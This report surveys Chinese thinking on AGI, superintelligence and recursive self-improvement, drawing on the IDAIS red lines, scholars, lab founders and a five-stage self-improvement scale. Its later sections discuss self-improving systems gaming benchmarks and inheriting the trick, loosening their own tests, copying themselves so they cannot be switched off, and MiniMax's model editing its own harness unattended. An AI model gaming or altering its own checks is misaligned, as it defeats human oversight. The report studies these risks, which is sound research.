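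The second IDAIS dialogue took place in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* has an item headed "Autonomous Replication or Improvement". According to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*, this item would bar an AI system from copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approved and helped.

The rule requires both human approval and human assistance, so a lab could not authorise a model to build its successor without further involvement. The rule would forbid recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense but would probably allow the looser version, in which people stay involved, so a lab could obey the red line and still gain a compounding lead.

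The statement shows that some eminent Chinese scientists took self-improving AI seriously more than two years before *Qiushi* wrote of an "intelligence explosion". *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, among the signatories. Fu's signature gives the statement some political weight, but as a retired diplomat she cannot commit the government.

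The scientists also met senior Chinese officials on the second day. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a report from the organisers' side, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, a news summary on Slashdot, took the officials' presence as tacit official endorsement. Both readings go beyond the evidence, because officials can politely welcome a proposal without intending to adopt it.

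At the next meeting, in Venice later that year, the scientists proposed a way to enforce the red lines. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross the lines, and governments could eventually make access to their markets depend on compliance, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

By 2026 the group's priorities had changed. The London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua's institute published in full in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), concentrates on criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It predicts that groups with very few resources will acquire some state-level hacking abilities within a year. It mentions loss of control near the end as a future risk and does not mention self-improvement. The scientists may simply have put the most urgent danger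 first.

In one London proposal, the scientists call for governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds for hacking ability, beyond which a model would need testing and perhaps a delayed release. This is awkward for Chinese labs because the scientists consider delay especially important for open-weight models, which many Chinese companies publish.

In September 2026 TC260, the official standards committee that issues the Safety Governance Framework, wrote that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" of learning, optimisation and "recursive self-improvement". MIRI quotes the passage in a later edition of its memo. The committee asked for "attention and vigilance" in case the speed and direction of the technology exceeded what people could foresee and control. This is much clearer than the Framework's 2025 edition, which mentioned a leap in intelligence without explaining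 it. TC260 describes self-improvement as already under way, which supports the first two premises of the American argument. In the quoted passage, the committee treats this as a problem of control and does not mention the advantage it might give one country.

### Su Ruolin and Jia Kai against the nuclear analogy

Zeng warned against an arms race but did not doubt that AI could lead to one. Other scholars think that comparing AI to an arms race is itself harmful. The most thorough criticism is *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the trap of the nuclear analogy") by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It appeared in a Peking University journal, with support from the National Social Science Fund, a state programme.

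They begin with the reasons for comparing AI to nuclear technology. Both have civilian and military uses, could cause catastrophes, and seem to need urgent control at a time of rivalry between two great powers. They think the comparison draws on the theory of "leading sectors", which holds that a country gains power by mastering the key technology of its age before others do. Britain's steam-powered textile industry and Germany's chemical industry are the usual examples. The theory resembles the American argument about AI because being first matters most in both, though the theory doesn't require a technology that improves itself.

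Su and Jia answer that a technology changes the balance of power only when it spreads through the economy. They cite Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, and the case of electricity, which took about 50 years to raise productivity. Then they set out three differences between AI and nuclear technology:

- **Spread.** Nuclear technology came out of secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has a limited range of uses. AI depends on open-source work, and much of its value appears only when people try it in many different settings. They think it resembles solar power more closely.
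- **Risk.** Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they do not always know who has the materials. With AI, neither regulators nor developers can say in advance what will go wrong, a condition that Su and Jia call "common ignorance" (共同无知). Great powers therefore find it harder to agree on what they must prevent.
- **Control.** A state can watch uranium, plutonium and large facilities. AI governance has to cover algorithms, data and chips, and many countries are already regulating it in their own ways.

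Su and Jia also think the comparison with the Cold War fails. The Soviet and American economies hardly depended on each other, whereas China and the United States trade heavily and many other countries matter. Su and Jia worry that describing technology as a contest one side must win could help bring about an arms race. They also accuse American hawks of choosing the analogy to build support for a harder line on China.

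Su and Jia's case is strong on the governance of AI and weaker on whether a lead would last. Their point about the spread of AI is relevant to the premise that rivals cannot copy a gain in time, because finished models do spread quickly. They take DeepSeek's open model as a sign that American restrictions cannot work, though they admit that it may not mean China has broken through the blockade. An open model lets others use the result of research, but it does not give them the chips to repeat the research at the same speed. Advanced chips are scarce, expensive and made in few places, so in this respect AI is more like nuclear technology than solar power.

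Su and Jia published before American labs began reporting how much of their research AI was doing, and they do not discuss self-improvement. Their argument does not depend on denying that AI could become extremely dangerous. They ask experts to separate short-term risks from long-term ones, so that "superintelligence" and doomsday scenarios do not distract from present problems. But their own idea of common ignorance weakens this argument, because people who cannot foresee AI's risks cannot be sure that the distant ones deserve less attention.

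### Xiao Qian on what the race leaves out

Xiao Qian, vice-dean of Tsinghua's Institute of AI International Governance, has put a softer version of this view to foreign readers. She wrote *Beyond the AI race* in August 2026 for China Daily's China Watch think tank, with a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily the paper's. She opens by saying that China has become one of the world's leading AI powers. She doesn't deny that there is a race, but calls the question of who is winning "important" but "increasingly incomplete".

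Xiao prefers to ask what kind of future countries are building with AI. She contrasts a vision of AI as a strategic asset, protected by export controls and alliances, with a vision of AI as a global public good, which she says China represents. A month later, State Security Minister Chen Yixin called AI the "main battlefield" of technological competition, so Beijing evidently holds both visions.

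She discusses loss of control, cyberattacks and military instability, but not AGI, superintelligence or self-improvement. Her answer to the race is mainly about values. An American who believes that a lead in AI grows over time could agree with all those values and still object that the winner would decide which vision prevailed. She could reply that the risks she lists cross borders whoever wins. Zeng makes the same point more strongly.

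Xiao says that China's rapid use of AI in factories, hospitals and banks creates a "continuous feedback loop between innovation and deployment". Such a loop could also give a country a growing lead, with the gains coming from users and data. But she gives no figures for how much deployment improves Chinese models, and she claims only that innovation and deployment help each other, not that each round goes faster than the last.

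### AGI as a break with the past

Two university reports from July 2026 assume that the change is close. The first is *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence") by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), which Fudan University's think tank issued for the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its expert advisers include Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body that drafts technical standards.

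Yang and his colleagues expect a rupture in AI's development, rather than the smooth progression many people assume from narrow systems through AGI to superintelligence. After the rupture, AI would stop being a tool and become a new kind of actor. Current regulation works by identifying a risk, estimating its size and then managing it. They think this would fail with superintelligence, because nobody could estimate the probabilities and because constant contact with machines would change the people making the judgement.

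They give self-improvement one sentence, in which they predict that superintelligent systems will be able to optimise themselves and produce new versions, citing a *Science* article on "the next intelligence explosion". They do not discuss how fast this would happen or whether one country would gain from it. Their sense that AGI is near comes largely from people who run laboratories, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expects it within five years, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

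The evidence for a rupture is thin. Their main case is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and later killed himself, and whose father is suing Google. The case is serious, but it involves an ordinary 2025 chatbot, which suggests that the dangers they have in mind can arise without a rupture. They also cite an ancient story in which the physician Bian Que watches a ruler's illness move from the skin to the marrow while the ruler refuses treatment. The moral is to act early, which is good advice for a disease that develops in stages, but a sudden rupture might give no early warning.

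Yang and his colleagues propose a contract between people and machines. The AI would monitor its own uncertainty, stop when two moral rules conflicted, and pass the conflict to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, scientists and members of the public. The report also gives people and superintelligent machines equal votes on changes to the contract. Yang and his colleagues argue that a machine would have no reason to obey commands, since people could not enforce them. But people could not enforce a contract either, so the machine would have to want to keep it, which brings back the problem of giving it the right goals.

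The Fudan team is also less alarmed than its vocabulary suggests. Its stated final goal is to make China a leading power in science and technology. It sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation and lists fairness and the digital divide among those that hinder it.

The second report, ShanghaiTech University's *通用智能相变后的宏观格局与机遇* (2026) ("The landscape and opportunities after the phase transition in general intelligence"), came out of a forum at the university in June. The Shanghai government and the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded ShanghaiTech together. The report dates the transition to November 24, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. It says that people drove AI until then, and that "AI drives AI" (AI驱动AI) since.

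The note uses that phrase for networks of agents that plan, carry out and correct long tasks with little human direction, though it sounds like recursive self-improvement. Its six-step account of how machines learn includes scientific discovery but not building better AI. The note also says that today's language models rely mainly on statistical patterns, and that they would have to reason about causes and test explanations to reach AGI.

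Most of the note is about firms and workers. It compares powerful AI inside old-fashioned companies to an engine on a narrow carriage road, and argues that middle managers who mainly pass on information will lose their purpose. If that is right, a country would have to reorganise its companies to gain much from better models. This applies only to economic gains, though, and a laboratory that uses AI to improve AI could move much faster than the economy around it.

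The note raises an unusual concern about losing control of AI. It predicts that AI will need more energy than the Earth's surface can supply, which would push computing into space, where people could no longer switch off a machine with its own solar power. The logic is sound as far as it goes, but the problem could come much sooner, because a system that copied itself onto enough computers on the ground would also be hard to switch off.

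### Little from the government's own think tanks

No study by four large official think tanks that deals directly with self-improving AI or the advantage of reaching AGI first appears in news coverage. The four are the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has ties to the intelligence services; the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry; the Development Research Center, which advises the State Council; and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the leading state academy in its field. This is weak evidence that no such studies exist, since these bodies write many reports for officials alone and foreign journalists cover few of their Chinese publications.

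The closest thing is the November article in *Study Times* by Fu Xiaoqiang, CICIR's president, but he does not say whether a lead in AI would grow by itself.

The Academy of Social Sciences has at least published a philosophical argument about an abrupt break in AI. Its main journal, *Social Sciences in China*, printed Yang Qingfeng's critique of the belief that AI develops continuously in November 2025, a year before *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion".

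## What the founders of Chinese AI labs say about AGI

Chinese founders talk about AGI more openly than ministers do, and some chose it as a goal early. Liang Wenfeng made it DeepSeek's purpose in 2023, almost three years before the Five-Year Plan called for exploring paths to it. But an ambitious goal can also help founders get the investors, researchers and official goodwill they need.

### Liang Wenfeng before and after R1

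By the time Liang started DeepSeek in May 2023, his hedge fund, High-Flyer, already relied on machine learning to make its investment decisions. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) describes DeepSeek as a vehicle for long-term basic research into AGI rather than an ordinary profit-seeking firm. By January 2025 Liang had given only two interviews, in 2023 and 2024, both to Waves (暗涌), an offshoot of the Chinese technology publisher 36Kr.

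In the 2024 interview he said that DeepSeek was aiming for AGI and making three bets: mathematics and code, multimodal AI, and natural language. He compared mathematics and code to the board game Go, because a machine can check its own answers and might learn a great deal by itself. He said multimodal AI might be necessary because an AGI may have to learn from the real world. He thought AGI could take two, five or ten years but would arrive within his generation's lifetime.

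After R1 made DeepSeek famous, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping but said almost nothing in public. His colleague Chen Deli, a senior researcher, spoke more openly in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a government-backed event. Chen said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to threaten some jobs within five to ten years and thought it might take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty. By then, he said, technology companies would have to act as society's defenders. Chen was talking about jobs, but if AGI means a machine that can do people's work, his forecast implies it could arrive between 2035 and 2045.

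### The leaked investor meeting

The fullest account of Liang's views is a transcript of an almost four-hour meeting with investors on May 20, 2026. It spread across the Chinese internet that July. The business site Huxiu published the text with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Software transcribed the recording without separating the speakers, so names and figures may be wrong.

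There are good reasons to accept the transcript's main points. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), a summary for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript. Bloomberg could not verify it, but *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cites people who said that Liang had suspended a second round of fundraising partly because reports of his comments frustrated him. The South China Morning Post had also described his commitment to AGI before the leak. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang had repeated this commitment to investors several times in May.

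In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" of AGI, which for him includes language models, step-by-step reasoning and agents, but not video or 3D generation. He regards products for consumers and businesses as by-products of the research. He sees the next big problem as continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its developers finish training it. He expects models to begin improving themselves after that, and embodied AI to come last.

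Multimodal AI was one of the three bets in 2024, but Huxiu's summary lists it among the components that DeepSeek will build as it needs them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that DeepSeek is moving towards multimodal AI because it considers this a prerequisite for AGI. Both accounts can be true, but Liang seems to have changed his mind about how much priority multimodal AI deserves.

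Liang gives no date for AGI. When an investor asked whether it would come gradually, he replied that it "has no critical point, but it is non-linear", because AI can speed up AI research, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. He does not define AGI precisely, but his answer about robots suggests that he has human labour in mind. He says most people's daily needs are physical, so AI will eventually need a body to meet them.

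He also argues against monopolizing the profits from AI. He says the market is so large that any company that tries to keep the benefits for itself will be left behind, and that restraint makes DeepSeek more likely to achieve AGI. Restraint also makes commercial sense. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, and he thinks those prices are low enough that other firms cannot make money by running its open models themselves.

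Liang told the investors that model companies could not take most of AI's profits, because the only gaps between them were in time and cost. This is in tension with the American argument that leads compound. He accepts that AI will accelerate AI research but doesn't expect the leading companies to shut the others out, and these views are compatible if rivals reach the same stage a little later. But his answer was mostly about competition among Chinese firms, and he had reason to lower investors' hopes of large profits.

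ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the meeting. It says Liang does not sound like he is racing against time, and adds that a company that is behind has reason to hope the race is far from over.

### Wu Yongming on superintelligence

In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That month, its chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI the company's ultimate goal and defined it as AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities. He reasoned that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's economic output. ChinaTalk recounted his argument in a debate it staged that spring on whether China was racing to AGI.

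In September 2025 he went further at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou. He said AGI now looked certain and was only a starting point. The end would be superintelligence, which would surpass people across the board. He described three stages:

1. **Emergence.** AI learns from people, mostly from what they have written.
2. **Autonomous action.** AI uses tools and assists people. Wu placed the present here.
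3. **Self-iteration.** AI has access to raw data from the physical world, improves itself and surpasses people.

In the third stage, models would help build their own training systems, improve their data and redesign their architecture. Wu expected superintelligence to help cure diseases, invent materials and perhaps make interstellar travel possible. He did not say when any of this would happen.

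Wu's certainty was therefore about the outcome. He was speaking at a sales event for a cloud business, which rents computing power to other AI developers and gains if they believe him. He also said that Alibaba would add to the 380 billion yuan. A company can announce spending like this because it expects superintelligence, or only because it expects demand for ordinary chatbots and agents to keep growing.

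### The AGI-Next meeting

Several of the main figures appeared together on January 10, 2026 at AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, organised it shortly after the company listed its shares in Hong Kong. The other speakers included Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin; Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models; and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had just joined Tencent. DeepSeek did not attend because its staff were busy finishing a new model, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, which translates about half of the proceedings.

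Tang told the audience that his laboratory began asking in 2019 whether machines could think even a little like people. It suspended work on graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, fields in which it had an international reputation, and moved everyone to large models. He called AGI a long-term undertaking with no quick results. He hoped that in 2026 better memory and continual learning might make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans".

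Tang also explained what he meant by superintelligence. He said computers can store more than people can, write programs too complex for people to handle, and search faster, and that combining these abilities might produce something that exceeds human ability "in certain areas". This is a much lower bar than Wu's, since a Go program already exceeds human ability in one area. Tang also thought it possible that machines would become aware of themselves and might one day be conscious.

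Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has a more practical definition. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he judges intelligence by behaviour, as the Turing test does. He describes one common view that AI becomes AGI when it reaches the average human level across a wide range of abilities. Once a company accepts such a standard, it can work backwards to a research plan, and meeting it becomes mainly a matter of time.

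Yang Zhilin spent most of his AGI-Next talk on how to train models more efficiently, but he also made a moral case for AGI, quoting an exchange with Kimi, his company's chatbot. The argument was that abandoning AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that people should not let fear stop progress. By early 2025 he had called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. He was describing how long the work would remain worthwhile, not forecasting when AGI would arrive.

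Lin Junyang associated AGI with an AI solving rare problems, the kind where a person has searched everywhere and found nobody who can help. He expected AI to advance steadily and thought the change felt sudden only to the public. But he worried about agents that decide for themselves what to do. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he was more concerned that a model would do something dangerous than that it would say something wrong.

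The closing speaker, Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, addressed the fear that machines might become conscious. He suggested that people running companies need not think that far ahead and could concentrate on machines that act and, later, on machines that bear responsibility.

### Yao Shunyu's AGI organisation

On June 5, 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a Tencent Cloud conference in Beijing that his personal goal was that "in China we should establish a long-term AGI organisation". NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Leads Tencent's AGI Push As China Expands AI Ambitions* takes the quote from CNBC. He thought such an organisation would need basic knowledge, products and exploration at the frontier. In the reported remarks, he did not set a deadline or define AGI.

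When critics said that Tencent had been slow to develop AI, Yao answered that AI was "a long-term game" whose second half was only beginning, according to Yicai's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*. A company that is behind has reason to say this, but Yao had already raised a related complaint at AGI-Next, where he had no Tencent product to promote. He said that Chinese researchers prefer problems that somebody has already shown to be solvable, and that too few take risks on new ideas. An organisation devoted to AGI would be one remedy.

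### Robin Li's doubts about the date

Robin Li runs Baidu, the search company that in March 2023 demonstrated ERNIE, one of China's first responses to ChatGPT. At a conference in Paris in May 2024, he said AGI was more than ten years away. Elon Musk was predicting 2026 at the time. A CNBC report, reposted in the blog Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), therefore gives Li's forecast as 2034 at the earliest.

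Li defined AGI as a computer as smart as a person. He said that the most powerful AI was far from this and that nobody knew how to get there. He said this before reasoning models and before agents that can write software for hours, so it may not reflect what he thinks now. He also had a commercial interest in scepticism, because he was urging Chinese firms to build applications, which Baidu wanted to host.

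Li's forecast is also less unusual than it seems. It is at the upper end of the two to ten years that Liang gave the same year, and Chen Deli's later warning is consistent with slower progress. Li differs from the other founders mainly in what he recommends doing in the meantime.

### Whether only DeepSeek pursues AGI

Founders of Chinese labs other than DeepSeek have also talked about pursuing AGI. Zhang Peng says AGI has been Zhipu's goal since its founding in 2019, four years before DeepSeek existed. By early 2025, Tang was talking about research on superintelligence and how to keep it under control, and Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, had compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's year-long retreat in the 1930s. The idea that DeepSeek is China's only AGI lab does have some basis, as CNBC wrote as late as June 2026 that Chinese companies had concentrated on applications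 while American ones pursued AGI.

How companies use their staff and computing power is better evidence of their commitment to AGI than their slogans, and DeepSeek stands out by this measure. According to ChinaTalk, it puts the vast majority of its resources into finding the limits of machine intelligence, and Liang told investors that commercial work took little effort. Lin Junyang said at AGI-Next that meeting delivery commitments alone used up most of his team's compute. A lab in that position can sincerely want AGI but have little compute left for AGI research.

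But the difference is smaller than it was. In the Momentum Works transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek should build a coding agent first, the same choice Zhipu made in early 2025. He also expects a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers in 2026. If technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would focus on selling access to its models, which he thinks would be enough to support a listed company. Other firms have given up more. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI, once a competitor in large models, had backed away from building them by early 2025.

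Several Chinese labs pursue AGI, and DeepSeek has been the most willing to put off making money from it. Yao's call for an AGI organisation shows that at least one large company had not yet built one that satisfied its chief scientist.

### Whether the labs stop at AGI

Another common view is that Chinese labs believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. The Asia Society's delegates left the Shanghai conference in July 2026 with a similar impression, that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and do not imagine a conscious or godlike system. Much of what the founders say fits this view. Zhang Peng's standard for AGI is the average person, Wu's first definition came with a calculation about wages, and Liang talks about food, clothing and housing.

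Wu's Apsara speech is a clear exception, because he made superintelligence the goal and AGI a step towards it. He runs one of China's largest AI investors, so he is hard to dismiss as eccentric. Tang uses the word in a weaker sense, but his interest in conscious machines does not fit the Asia Society's description. Liang avoids the word in the Momentum Works transcript, yet he says there that AI can go beyond everything people know. His example is AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with a move human players had never seen. He adds that AI may have a ceiling nobody can see yet.

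The Asia Society is therefore right that AGI is usually defined in practical terms, but such a definition does not rule out belief in something beyond it. The founders differ more clearly from American lab leaders in what they leave out. Wu and Liang both expect AI to help improve AI, but neither argues that the first company to achieve this would gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI also discuss the dangers of such systems at length, whereas Wu described almost only benefits and Liang's investors did not ask him about the dangers.

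The founders may be not mentioning the race for tactical reasons. A Chinese founder who announced that his company intended to dominate the world through superintelligence would give Washington an argument for tighter chip controls, and might alarm Beijing as well. But Liang did not raise the idea in a closed meeting either, though he was willing to say there that DeepSeek could obtain chips that do not comply with the rules. Caution is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

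### Money, recruits and official favour

The simplest reason to doubt these statements is that talk of AGI helps to sell shares. Zhang's interview came just before Zhipu's listing and AGI-Next just after it, and DeepSeek was preparing to apply for a listing when Liang's remarks leaked. But talk of AGI did not always attract Chinese investors. In 2024 Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent venture capitalist, called people who believed in AGI delusional. He softened only in February 2025, when he said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". Liang had committed himself to AGI before then, while complaining that investors wanted quick returns.

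Momentum Works reports that he also put his own money into DeepSeek, supplying 40% of the 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, and he told the other investors that a full turn to commercial work was far off. His wealth more than doubled after the round, to $36 billion by Bloomberg's estimate, but if he had only wanted to raise money, he could have promised the investors more.

Recruitment probably matters more than fundraising. Liang said DeepSeek's first few dozen employees would not have joined if they had cared mainly about getting rich or going public, and he called keeping the team together the company's one essential interest. Yao's appeal for an AGI organisation came while Chinese firms were hiring researchers from Silicon Valley, where AGI is a common ambition. A founder who uses the goal to attract such people has to make some effort to pursue it, because they can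 leave if he doesn't.

A wish to please officials is a weaker explanation for the early statements. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile, reported at the time that Liang had been invited to a government symposium in January 2025. But ChinaTalk's sceptic observes that the government work report Liang went there to discuss promoted AI Plus and practical applications. A founder who wanted to please officials in those years would have done better to talk about industrial uses of AI than about AGI.

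The incentive to declare an interest in AGI has since grown. The Five-Year Plan has made AGI an approved subject, local authorities helped to organise the event at which Yao spoke, and a national AI investment fund was among DeepSeek's backers in the June round. Weeks earlier, Liang had told investors that the government would not give him "a single cent". New declarations from companies that took up AGI after 2025 therefore deserve more suspicion than those of Liang and Tang, who chose it when it was less fashionable. Among the companies that took it up later, Alibaba has committed a large sum of money, while Yao has so far only stated a personal goal.

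## How Chinese researchers define and pursue self-improving AI

Wu Yongming of Alibaba described self-improving AI briefly in a speech. In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions published a full paper on it, *The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement*. By then several Chinese labs had published figures for self-improvement loops that they said were already running. These claims bear on the argument that a lead in AI would compound because, as Qian explains, Americans who make that argument usually assume that Chinese labs are not close to such a loop.

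### The five stages

The researchers classify an AI system by how many of the decisions about its own improvement it makes without people. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a South China Morning Post article that the broadcaster republished, describes the stages:

1. **Execution.** People design the improvement procedure, and the AI carries it out.
2. **Choice of method.** The AI chooses how to upgrade itself.
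3. **Choice of experience.** The AI works out what new information or experience it needs.
4. **Adaptation after release.** The AI adjusts to changes it meets once people are using it.
5. **Improving the improver.** The AI keeps refining the methods that it uses to improve AI.

Suppose a lab wants its model to fix software bugs more reliably. In the first stage, the model runs a routine, written by engineers, that collects the bugs it failed to fix, retrains it on correct answers and tests it again. In the second, the model decides whether retraining, new tools or different instructions would help most. In the third, it finds that it fails mainly on databases and creates practice tasks about them. In the fourth, it keeps learning as its users' software changes. In the fifth, it concludes that its way of choosing experiments wastes time and adopts a better one, which its successors will also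 use. CNA describes the third and fourth stages together, so the line between them is less clear than those between the other stages.

This scale differs from the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic uses, which tracks how much of the work AI does. A lab whose agents did most of the engineering, but only by methods that people had chosen, would rank high on Epoch's scale but be in the first stage of the Chinese one. So Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude "leads" is a poor guide to which stage Claude has reached.

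### Why an improvement has to last

According to CNA, the Chinese researchers count an improvement as recursive self-improvement only if it outlasts the task that produced it and successor systems inherit it. A chatbot correcting one of its answers does not qualify, because the next conversation starts from the same model. Without these requirements, a lab could run thousands of rounds without any of them building on earlier ones.

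*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, gives a more formal version of this rule. In each round, the current generation of the system carries out tasks and adds records of them to a data store. An improvement procedure then uses the stored data to produce the next generation. A change counts as inherited only if the procedure keeps it because of evidence in that data and later generations start from it. The procedure can also change itself.

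A system's growth in ability depends heavily on whether the procedure for improving it also gets better. If the first round of improvement adds one unit of ability and every later round adds the same amount, ten rounds add 10 units. If each round adds 1.2 times as much as the one before, ten rounds add about 26 units, and the gap in ability between an early starter and a late one keeps widening. But if each round adds only 0.8 times as much as the one before, because the easy improvements run out, ten rounds add about 4.5 units and no number of rounds can add more than 5.

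The stages describe how independent an AI is, not whether its gains will grow or shrink. Gains could still shrink in the fifth stage, and they could grow even in the first, because a more capable model may carry out a fixed procedure faster and with fewer mistakes. A lab could therefore gain a compounding lead well before the last stage.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robotics research, assesses a system's independence separately from the evidence that it has improved, which it grades from L0 to L3. At L0, a system adapts within one task. At L1, it gains a lasting ability. At L2, the improvement process itself changes, and later versions inherit the change. At L3, tests confirm that the system has become better at improving. Only L3 evidence would directly support the premise that each better model speeds up work on the next.

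### One system on the scale

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a system that its developers place on what appears to be the same five-level scale. A language model reads a task description and writes a package of skills for an embodied agent (a robot or something that acts like one). Other software tries the package on practice layouts and records each result. The language model reads the results and revises the latest version, and the software keeps the best version so far. The developers then test the package on layouts that no version has encountered.

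The developers credit the loop with carrying out improvements, choosing strategies and acquiring experience, the first three stages. They don't claim the fifth, because only the skills improve, while the language model that writes them keeps the same weights, instructions, tools and method of diagnosing faults. They also have the model write independent drafts from scratch, which helps to separate real improvement from the luck of making many attempts.

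According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, a second system, A-Evolve-Training, tried different techniques for training a 30-billion-parameter language model over four rounds and used the results to change its approach to later experiments. That places it in at least the second stage. The model's benchmark scores rose only modestly, and four rounds are too few to tell whether the gains were growing or shrinking.

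### Safeguards, costs and the missing date

According to CNA, the researchers behind the five-stage scale want developers to confirm in verified testing environments that an update is safe and useful before releasing it. Live Science reports that they also see a need for human supervision to ensure that successive versions bring real gains. A model can raise its benchmark score by exploiting a weakness in the test. This would be a bigger problem in a self-improving system, which would keep the trick and pass it on to every later version.

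Such tests work only if the AI cannot alter them. *Who Improves the Robot?* describes inherited changes that can alter the part of the procedure that checks whether an update was an improvement. A fifth-stage system that could do this might loosen its own tests, so people would have to keep some of them outside its control. CNA does not report who the researchers think should run the tests, or what a lab should do if a version fails.

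The proposed safeguards are also looser than the red line that Andrew Yao and other scientists endorsed in Beijing in March 2024, which bars AI from improving itself without human approval and help. People could still approve each step in the five-stage plan, but they would help less in the final stage, and the title refers to a future AI that needs no human help.

The researchers acknowledge that self-improvement could require enormous amounts of computing power, and that it would be pointless if building and testing each new model cost more than the improvement was worth. But they also hope it would cut the labour and computing costs of developing large models. Both could be true if a lab spent heavily at first and saved money later, but Live Science does not report how long this might take.

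The researchers give no timetable. CNA reports that they expect progress to vary by field, with a fairly clear path in software engineering and much harder ones in robotics and scientific discovery. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself was "nonsense". He said a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. His objection is strongest against the last stage, because a lab could gain a good deal from the earlier stages while people still supplied the chips and ran the tests.

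Kayla Blomquist, co-founder of the Oxford China Policy Lab, where Qian works, told Live Science that the paper does not offer a practical road map. She also expects responsibility to pass to AI gradually, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

### MiniMax's "self-evolution"

In February 2026, six months before the five-stage paper appeared, MiniMax said that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code, according to Qian. In May, Anthropic reported about the same share for its merged code. Engineers commit code when they save a change to a project and merge it when they accept the change into the main version, so MiniMax's figure may include code that its engineers later rejected.

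On March 18 MiniMax released M2.7 and said the model had taken on 30% to 50% of the work in certain research and development scenarios, as CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) reports. MiniMax's own account applies the figure more narrowly, to the daily workflow of its reinforcement learning team, which trains models through trial and reward. A researcher discusses an idea for an experiment with an AI agent, which then reviews earlier research, prepares data, starts and monitors the experiment, reads the logs and fixes faults in the code. Researchers step in for important decisions.

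By Amdahl's law, the team would work 1.4 to 2 times as fast if M2.7 did its share of that workflow instantly. The actual gain was presumably smaller, since the agent takes time and people have to check its work.

An early version of M2.7 also built the harness for this work, meaning the tools, memory and instructions that let a model act as an agent. In a separate test, MiniMax had M2.7 work unattended for more than 100 rounds to improve a model's programming performance. In each round, it studied failed attempts, planned a change, edited the harness code, ran an evaluation and decided whether to keep the change. It found better sampling settings, which control how varied a model's answers are. It also wrote more specific working instructions and added a check that catches an agent stuck in a loop.

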